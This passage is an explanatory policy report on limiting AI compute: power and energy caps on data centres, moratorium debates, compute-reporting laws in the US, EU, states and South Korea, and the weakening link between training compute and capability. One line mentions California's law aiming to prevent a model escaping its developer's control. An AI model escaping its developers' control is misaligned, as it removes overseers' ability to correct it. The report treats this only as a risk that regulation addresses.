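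A per-company cap would need a rule for whether electricity counts toward the company that owns the chips or the one that uses them. At Colossus 1, the older of SpaceX's two Memphis sites, SpaceX owns the chips and Anthropic uses all of them. OpenAI also rents nearly all of its compute. If the cap applied to owners, a developer could avoid it by renting from several cloud providers. If it applied to users, the regulator would need to see rental contracts, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that the arrangement at any given site is often secret.

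A national cap avoids both problems inside the border, but one developer could still buy up most of the allowance, and developers could still rent chips abroad. Equal national caps would also allow very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of China's largest AI sites gets 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt. Colossus 2, in the United States, gets about 1,180 per megawatt. At those rates, a treaty that gave both countries the same number of megawatts would give the United States about two and a half times as much compute, so China would have good reason to reject it.

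Whether a cap limits power or annual energy matters especially for training. AI data centres typically use 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average. If a regulator gave a company the energy that a 100 MW site uses at 70%, about 613,000 MWh a year, the company could build a 200 MW site, run it at full power for 128 days and switch it off for the rest of the year. It would meet the energy cap and train twice as fast as a 100 MW power cap allows. An energy cap suits a climate target but does less than a power cap to limit the size of a cluster.

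An energy cap on all computing is easier to enforce than one on AI alone, because the regulator needs only the meter reading, but AI could still grow under it by displacing other work. AI made up about a quarter of data-centre workloads in 2025, according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, an essay by Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge. AI workloads could therefore, in principle, quadruple within a fixed total. A cap on AI alone needs a test for what counts as AI. Purser objects that the equipment test in the federal bill would also cover ordinary corporate and cloud data centres, which increasingly have the same dense racks.

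A fixed electricity allowance permits the growth in the table above, while a declining one can cancel it. If allowances could be traded, the electricity would go to whoever earns most from it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that electricity costs an American AI data centre less than 5% of its annual revenue under their baseline assumptions, so AI firms could pay many times the normal price for an allowance. A tradable cap on all computing would therefore probably reduce other computing before AI. If only AI firms could trade, the cap would still limit their total electricity use, but the richest developers could buy smaller developers' allowances and still carry out very large training runs.

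### How firms would respond

Existing sites would keep running, and operators could use more of their capacity. Raising average use from 70% to 80% would give 14% more compute with no new equipment. Some idle time is for maintenance, so operators couldn't gain much more this way.

Developers could also move chips from serving users to research. According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. Moving half of the inference chips to research would raise its research compute by 50%, and moving all of them would double it. The compute for a single model could grow by more, because final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research spending, and so perhaps an eighth of the total. A company that stopped everything else could make a single run at least eight times as large. It would give up its revenue and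 its experiments, so this is realistic for a few weeks or in a national emergency, but hardly as a normal way of doing business.

Replacing old chips is slower and more expensive, but it has no such drawback. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists the power need of the site's first 100,000 H100s as 139 MW. In July 2025 the owner added B200 chips worth 76,000 H100-equivalents that needed 62 MW, which is 1.7 times as much compute per megawatt. If the owner replaced all the older chips with B200s, the site would go from 276,000 to about 417,000 H100-equivalents on the same 340 MW, a gain of about 50%. The swap would cost about $7 billion, based on Epoch AI's standard estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking. The owner could still use the old chips anywhere it could find power for them.

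The effects of these responses multiply. A developer held to fixed power for two years could triple its research compute by doubling its total compute with better chips and shifting enough from serving users to raise research compute by another 50%. OpenAI's total compute grew 17-fold over its last two years. An effective cap would therefore still leave developers with much less compute than they would otherwise have, but whether firms could escape the cap altogether matters more than how they adapt to it.

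Data centres can avoid a limit on grid connections, such as the pause in Texas, by generating electricity on site, but this does not avoid a limit on the power a site may draw from any source. On-site generation can also be quick. Ostrovsky cites the 140 MW data centre that xAI brought online in 122 days with gas turbines. Epoch AI calculated in June that the generating equipment for xAI's Colossus 2 could support about 900 MW of computing hardware. xAI put those turbines just over the state line in Mississippi, possibly for faster approval.

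Connected sites could also free up grid capacity by agreeing to shut down when demand peaks. If they gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption, equal to about 22 hours at full power, the existing American grid could carry another 76 GW. That is about two and a half times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. Operators haven't yet solved the technical problems of doing this at scale.

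### Would building move elsewhere?

The best evidence on relocation is indirect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of the same 100 MW data centre in ten countries, from construction and tax through to 12 years of revenue. Delay was the most damaging of the changes they tested on an American site worth about $10 billion:

| Change | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
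| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity costs double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because a full 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month, and a developer that waits for compute may also fall behind its rivals. Cheap land and labour matter much less than avoiding delay, because about 70 to 80% of the capital cost is computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere. The table also suggests that an electricity tax would be a weak substitute for a cap, since even doubling the electricity price removes only about 4% of a site's value.

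The United Arab Emirates, where a project takes about 22 months, ranks first in the default case, and the United States ranks second. Germany, at 42 months, ranks last. Adding one year to American projects drops the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A one-year moratorium would cause roughly that delay, so it would give developers a reason to consider building abroad.

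It is much harder to estimate how many megawatts would move abroad. The model ranks countries by returns but doesn't predict whether projects will move. The gaps between countries are also small. The Emirates lead the United States by 3.5%, less than the roughly 8.5% that a 5% rise in revenue adds to a site's value, and a prolonged war with Iran would push the Emirates down to sixth. The model relies mainly on public data and leaves out Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, two obvious destinations. The paper favours building AI in democracies and recommends faster permits, so understating the harm from delay would weaken its case, though it describes its conclusions as tentative.

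The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and no other region could quickly take over its growth. Purser cites a projection that the Middle East's data-centre capacity will rise from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years, but the five largest American AI sites already have 4.4 GW of computing hardware between them. Relocation was easier during Singapore's pause, the usual example, because Singapore is a small country and there was spare land and power next door. Two of the large foreign sites that Epoch AI tracks are across the border in Johor.

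Developers can move a project to another American state more easily than to another country, because the chips, customers and export law stay the same. A halt in New York or Oregon may therefore have little effect on national compute while construction continues in Ohio and Indiana. Nobody seems to have measured how much construction the state halts have moved, and the halts are probably too recent for a good estimate.

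### The dispute over moratoria as AI-safety policy

Sanders argues for a federal halt on the grounds that AI is advancing faster than Congress can respond. When he announced the plan, he quoted AI executives' predictions of mass job losses and the 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. The halt would give legislators time to write rules and give the industry a strong reason to let those rules pass.

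Some of his critics share the worry but doubt the remedy. Purser asks what Congress would do with the extra time, and would prefer that it protect whistleblowers and fund a safety institute with the power to require tests of frontier models. Within the AI-safety community, opponents of the bill argue that even a full year's freeze might delay frontier AI by only months, because companies would use their existing chips more efficiently and arrange power supplies for when building resumed. They would prefer a treaty that inspectors could verify. Supporters in the same community answer that delay is valuable in itself, and that a freeze would also slow the discovery of better methods, because researchers need growing compute for their experiments. Some also value the signal it would send to other governments if the United States halted construction because it considered advanced AI dangerous.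 The arithmetic above favours the critics if the measure is a one-year halt on permits, and the supporters if construction really stopped for several years, though there is little sign that Congress would agree to that.

Purser's other main objection is that data centres are a poor chokepoint. Nuclear non-proliferation worked fairly well because weapons need rare materials, while a data centre needs land, power, cooling, fibre and chips, and only the chips are hard to get elsewhere. The sponsors answer with a clause that bans exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. This addresses relocation and uses the one input over which the United States has real leverage. Purser thinks it would waste that leverage, since allies would have to adopt American labour and environmental priorities to get chips, and long-lasting controls push other countries to make their own chips. The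 critics seem right on this point about the bill as written. A narrower clause, tied only to safety rules, would be easier for allies to accept and would still prevent much of the relocation.

*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that electricity use is not a problem in itself, and that bans and caps penalise scale when they should deal with specific harms such as higher bills. It notes that data centres will account for less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, and recommends that the government measure energy per unit of useful work. *Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) argues on environmental grounds against relying on efficiency, because companies reinvest the savings in more computing and total use of electricity and water keeps rising. It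 says those who want to expand should have to show that the total burden will fall. Neither argument is about AI risk. ITIF has a fair point if the aim is lower household bills, since a rule on who pays for the grid can protect them more directly. But a measure meant to slow AI has to limit scale, and a standard for energy per unit of work would help operators fit more compute into each megawatt.

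Some on the left also oppose moratoria. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls them a strategic blunder that would probably worsen the concentration of wealth they are meant to stop. A freeze could well have that effect by making existing sites scarcer and more valuable. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and a newcomer could not build its own sites. Sanders's bill partly addresses this by ending the halt only once Congress has made sure that workers share in the gains from AI, but until then the owners of existing sites would collect the higher rents.

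Critics who favour AI regulation fear that a moratorium led by Sanders will tie AI safety to the left and to weak arguments about water, and make it harder to pass rules aimed at dangerous models. A reader of Purser's essay replied that coalitions usually begin with people who join for different reasons, and that the bill introduces AI risk to people worried about the environment or the job market. The halts in Texas show that Republicans will restrict data centres too, but those halts were not about AI risk, so they don't show whether the same voters would support one meant to slow AI.

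## What do compute reporting rules require of developers today?

As of December 2026, the European Union is the only major jurisdiction where a developer must notify a regulator because a training run is large. Most laws with a compute threshold instead require a developer to write safety documents and report accidents once it has trained a large enough model. None of the laws below requires anyone to report a large computing cluster.

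Each of these duties gives a government different information. A training-run report shows what a company is building, sometimes before the model exists. A cluster report shows who has the computing power to build such a model, and where. A safety document describes how a company handles its models, and the public often sees it only when a model is released. The United States required training-run and cluster reports from 2023 until January 2025, and some American states have since passed laws requiring safety documents.

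| Rule | Status | Training-run report | Cluster report | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Above 10^26 FLOP | At 10^20 FLOP/s | Test results, to the government only |
| EU AI Act | In force | Above 10^25 FLOP | No | Above 10^25 FLOP, mostly for the regulator |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | No | Above 10^26 FLOP, public |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force | No | No | From 10^26 FLOP, to a ministry |
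| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No | No | Above 10^26 FLOP, public |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | No | No | Similar to California, plus yearly audits from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force | Voluntary access to models, no FLOP figure | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | No | No | Above 10^26 FLOP, public |

### The American order of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Its reporting section relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Companies developing powerful general models had to tell the government about any training under way or planned. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected those weights, and what their own testers had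 found when trying to make the model do harm. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

The order set default thresholds that the Commerce Department could later change. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered clusters of machines in one data centre that had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory do 10^20 operations per second.

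The cluster duty covered roughly those sites that could complete a reportable run within a month. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, its 10^20 FLOP/s threshold equals 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 100 MW site in the earlier example has the same capacity and needs about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Colossus 2 now has about 11 times that site's capacity.

The order also directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers. By default, a company would have to report a run only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster of the reportable size.

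The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the relevant companies in January 2024. That September, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) proposed a permanent system. Companies would have emailed the department every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that they had under way or planned within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions about security, ownership of the model weights and safety tests. For seven quarters after a report, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that each quarter.

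The burden would have been small, since the department expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The department justified the rule mainly by the defence industry's need to know which models existed, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could misuse them.

The proposal also changed what the thresholds covered. It dropped the condition that a cluster's machines be in one data centre and raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It defined training to include reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores on its attempts. But it applied the threshold of 10^26 operations to a single "training run", whereas the order had counted all the computing used to train a model. A company that split training into two stages, each below the threshold, might have argued that it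 had nothing to report.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The department had not finalized its rule, so the quarterly reports never began. The department had promised to keep companies' answers confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how useful the information was.

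### The EU's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act's compute rules. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission uses them when it enforces the Act.

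The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider (the company that offers it under its own name) must keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The guidelines exempt narrow models even above this threshold, such as a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. The technical documents must cover the computing and energy used in training, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sees them only if it requests them.

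Under the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk that could spread widely through the EU market or society.

The second of those conditions matters most in practice. A site the size of Colossus 2, working on one model at 40% utilisation, would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over six hours, so a two-week deadline that started only at the crossing could easily expire after training had ended. Because developers allocate computing well in advance, the guidelines expect them to estimate the total before the main run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start from the estimate. A developer whose estimate is lower must keep tracking the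 total and notify the Commission if it rises above the threshold.

The notification gives the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explains how the company reached the estimate. The guidelines don't list the location of the chips among the required details, so a company can notify the Commission of a large training run without saying where it will take place.

A provider can argue in the notification that its model isn't among the most advanced, using evidence such as test scores. The provider bears the burden of proof and must meet the obligations while the Commission decides. It can't cite safeguards as a reason, because the Commission considers a dangerous model to need supervision even if it has good safeguards.

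Providers above the threshold must test their models, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists the code's reporting deadlines, which range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code, Musk's company has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that they comply.

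These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A July 2026 package of amendments delayed other parts of the Act but left its core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can demand documents, test models itself and order changes. Under Article 101 of the Act, the maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can also classify the model as a systemic risk on its own initiative.

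The European Commission sent its first formal demands for information on August 29, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, security and outside testing, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Neither set seems to have concerned missing compute notifications, so the Commission has yet to test the notification duty in public.

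The notification duty applies to models that a company places on the EU market, and the Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Commission does count some internal uses, such as running a model that is essential to a service the company sells. But a developer that trained a very large model in the United States and used it only for its own research might never have to notify the Commission.

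### How to count FLOP

A compute threshold needs rules for what to count, and the Commission's guidelines have the most detailed ones. They accept two methods. One is to calculate compute from the hardware, as in the earlier 100 MW example, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the utilisation and the time. In one of the guidelines' examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

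The other method works from the model's design. For a standard language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. The guidelines give this formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters, so for those it makes sense to count only the active parameters.

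The guidelines' general principle is that a developer should count all computing that adds to the model's abilities before release. It produces some surprising results:

| Counts towards the EU total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run, fine-tuning and anything else that adjusts the model's parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
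| The earlier training of any weights the developer starts from or merges in | Training a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

Leaving out exploratory research makes compute much easier to count, but the total then omits the experiments that use most of a company's research compute.

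The exclusion for teacher models could allow a company to train a huge model, keep it private and use it to teach a small one that stays below the threshold. The rule on synthetic data narrows this loophole considerably, because the compute the teacher uses to generate private training data does count towards the small model's total. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token. A teacher with 500 billion active parameters that generated 10 trillion tokens would use 10^25 FLOP, so the small model would reach the EU threshold before its own training began. With one trillion tokens, the teacher would add only 10^24 FLOP, and a small model could stay below the threshold.

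Developers must count every operation equally, however many bits it uses. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore speed up a run without lowering its reported total. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. This margin is reasonable for a forecast made before training, though it leaves some doubt about models near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass that threshold within months, so most important models should soon be well above it.

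### State laws and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is meant to prevent catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

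Companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must additionally publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their model weights. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so a promise that was once voluntary is now enforceable. The penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote names only these large developers.

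California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to announce training runs. The state may still learn about an unreleased model, because large developers must send it a summary every three months of any catastrophic risks they have found from using their own models internally. In that respect, SB 53 requires more than the EU's notification duty. But the summary covers the use of a model, so it may arrive well after training has finished.

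New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53 and uses the same compute threshold, but requires a more detailed framework and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also register with the state, which had opened registration by November, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

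Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could show whether a company follows its published framework. Neither California nor New York requires regular outside checks of this.

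South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. A government decree sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute and adds conditions on how advanced and risky a system is. Companies whose systems meet these criteria must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for handling accidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

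### What Washington has now

The federal government replaced Biden's mandatory reports with a voluntary scheme that has no compute threshold. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, mainly to protect computer systems from AI-assisted attacks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models" by testing their hacking abilities on a classified benchmark. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise a compulsory licence for new models.

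A test of ability can catch a dangerous model that a FLOP threshold would miss because it used little compute. But officials can test a model only once it works, whereas a developer can estimate its FLOP before training begins. The criteria are also secret, so outsiders can't tell which models qualify. The Congressional Research Service says the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

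The scheme may not be fully voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department let them return on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

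Congress has a more formal alternative before it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its duties increase with the size of the company, measured over the previous three years:

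| Developer | Additional test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register, and report risks from internal use every three months |
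| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also submit to assessments at least every six months by a verifier that the government has licensed |

Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million for each day they continued. The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold as technology changed, but not lower it.

The bill would not bring back either of the duties in Biden's order, despite the word "reporting" in its full title. Companies would have to register their names, offices, owners and contacts, but not their training runs or clusters. The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but to use that power during training, the Secretary would first have to know about the training. At the very large companies, the licensed verifiers might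 provide that information, since they would have access to internal records and would have to refer imminent dangers within 72 hours. At other companies, the government would depend mostly on incident reports and, for those classed as large, quarterly summaries.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers where these concern catastrophic risk. It refers to "new" obligations, so it is unclear whether existing laws are covered. But it also bars states from enforcing such obligations, so it would probably displace the core of the Californian, New York and Illinois laws.

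### Which laws would cover a given model?

Take a model with 500 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens. Its main training run uses:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. On the 100 MW site from the earlier example, the main run would take about 26 days and the reinforcement learning about six more. Suppose the developer sells the model worldwide and has several billion dollars in revenue.

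| Rule | After the main run (9 × 10^25) | After reinforcement learning (1.1 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered |
| California SB 53 | Not covered | Covered |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Not covered | Covered |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Not covered | Above the compute figure; other conditions apply |
| Executive Order 14110, before its revocation | Not covered | Covered |
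| Commerce Department's 2024 proposal | Not covered | Unclear, since neither stage alone passes 10^26 |
| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it | Not covered | Covered |
| Executive Order 14409 | Depends on hacking ability | Depends on hacking ability |

The developer's first report on this model would go to the EU. The model's planned training compute is 11 times the EU threshold, so the developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of making that estimate, possibly before training started. The later reinforcement learning would not create a new model under EU law, because the guidelines count everything a provider does after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

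In California, the model would pass 10^26 FLOP halfway through the reinforcement learning, about three days in. A developer that had planned this stage from the start would probably count as a frontier developer earlier, because the law also covers developers that have begun training such a model. One that decided on it later could become subject to the law in the middle of a routine improvement. Developers therefore need to keep a running total of the compute used for each model. A developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP would have no obligations under the California law for that model.

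If the developer's estimate for the main run were also off by up to 30%, the error the EU permits, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26 FLOP. The model would be far above the EU threshold throughout that range, but it could be above or below the American one.

The answer changes again if a second company does the reinforcement learning, for example on a model whose weights the first company has published. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The second company's 2 × 10^25 FLOP would fall short of that threshold, which is 3 × 10^25 here. The FRONTIER Act's definition adds the compute from the original training run to any compute "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a literal reading, the second company would have made a frontier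 model, although it supplied less than a fifth of the total compute.

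## Does training compute pick out the models that need oversight?

Training compute is still a reasonable way to find the largest new models, which are probably the ones most worth examining, but it is a poor way to show that smaller models are safe. It has become less reliable since 2024 because developers have found more ways to improve a model without a larger training run.

### The case for a first filter

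Regulators want to oversee only the dangerous models, but nobody can measure danger directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a useful threshold is therefore a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case that training compute is the best compromise.

Heim and Koessler favor compute thresholds partly because a developer can estimate the FLOP before training starts, when a regulator can still ask for better security. The estimate costs almost nothing to make, and a cloud company can check it from a customer's chip use without seeing the training data or the model's design. A developer that cuts its training compute to evade a threshold gets a weaker model. And since compute is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and start-ups. Heim and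 Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million.

Models trained with more compute are, on average, more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, cites data on 231 language models in which those trained with more compute generally had lower prediction error. Compute is a weaker guide to average scores across many tests, and an unreliable guide to performance on any single task.

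Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter. They argue that compute predicts error, error predicts ability and ability predicts risk, but that each link is loose. Under their proposal, a developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model and take a few precautions. The test results would determine which safeguards it had to keep. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and add that courts could treat high compute as a sign that a developer should have foreseen harm. Lennart Heim co-wrote all three works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent authors would be.

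Some critics reject even the modest version. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who thinks the link between compute and risk is so uncertain and changeable that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for. Their reply answers the worry about false alarms well, since tests can clear a harmless model, but it is weak on dangerous models that the filter misses, because nobody has to test them.

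Compute thresholds set for general models can miss specialised biological models, which need about 100 times less compute and whose ability depends more on the quality of their data. A threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a great many researchers. Biden's order set a separate, lower threshold for these models, but the EU and Californian laws do not.

### Why the link has weakened

Algorithmic progress lowers the compute that a given ability requires. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of the rate, which range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Developers could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP in about two years at the slowest rate, or in seven months at the fastest. That range is too wide for a legislator to sensibly write a schedule for lowering the compute threshold into law.

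A fixed compute threshold can therefore include a less capable model and exclude a more capable one. Epoch AI lists GPT-4, from 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. Epoch AI thinks o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that is far better at mathematics and programming, probably falls below the threshold.

Much of that improvement comes from reasoning training, in which a model practises hard problems and learns to work through them at length. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on top of it. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's original training, but scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before it answered.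 They argue that spending the same extra compute on more of the original kind of training would have made almost no difference.

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the original training, because later stages usually added about 1% to the total. This advice was soon out of date. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about a fifth of the compute for its R1 model on later stages, and in 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. The EU and California were right to count these stages, but their laws give every operation the same weight, so they understate the ability of models that get an unusually large share of it from reasoning training. Reasoning training has had a large effect on the frontier. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the index in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*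 has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without such training.

Compute at run time is harder to fit into a threshold. A model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. It still needs a way to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a program that either runs or crashes and hard for a business plan. If the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example wrote 100 answers of 10,000 tokens each, it would use about 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

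*Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a model that uses much more compute at run time might need only 10^24 FLOP of training to reach an ability that takes 10^26 in a model that answers in one pass. It also finds that no existing threshold regime bases any duty on run-time compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of a model's ability should include run-time compute. That is right in principle, but a developer can't know before training how much compute each user will later spend on a problem, and a total across all users would mostly measure the model's popularity.

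Distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher", creates a different gap. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. Distillation is now routine, and Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly from a much larger one called Behemoth. The EU's rules count only part of the teacher's compute. The teacher may also belong to another developer. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained partly on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's original training.

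More compute does not guarantee a better model. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, yet assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI's training methods were less advanced than its competitors'.

Even so, the companies with the most compute can also use reasoning training, distillation and long run times. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind expect the biggest spenders to keep developing the most advanced abilities. If they are right, a compute threshold will usually catch a new dangerous ability when it first appears, but miss many of the models that later acquire it with less compute.

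### How many models cross the thresholds?

A compute threshold is useful only if regulators can examine the models it catches. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) forecast how many models would cross each threshold. It used projections of the world's total AI compute and assumed that 40% would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. It then randomly drew the largest model's share of that training compute, mostly between 5% and 50%, and divided the rest according to past patterns, with about 90% going to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The simulation added models to each size band until the compute ran out, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

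| Training compute | By end of 2025 | By end of 2026 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
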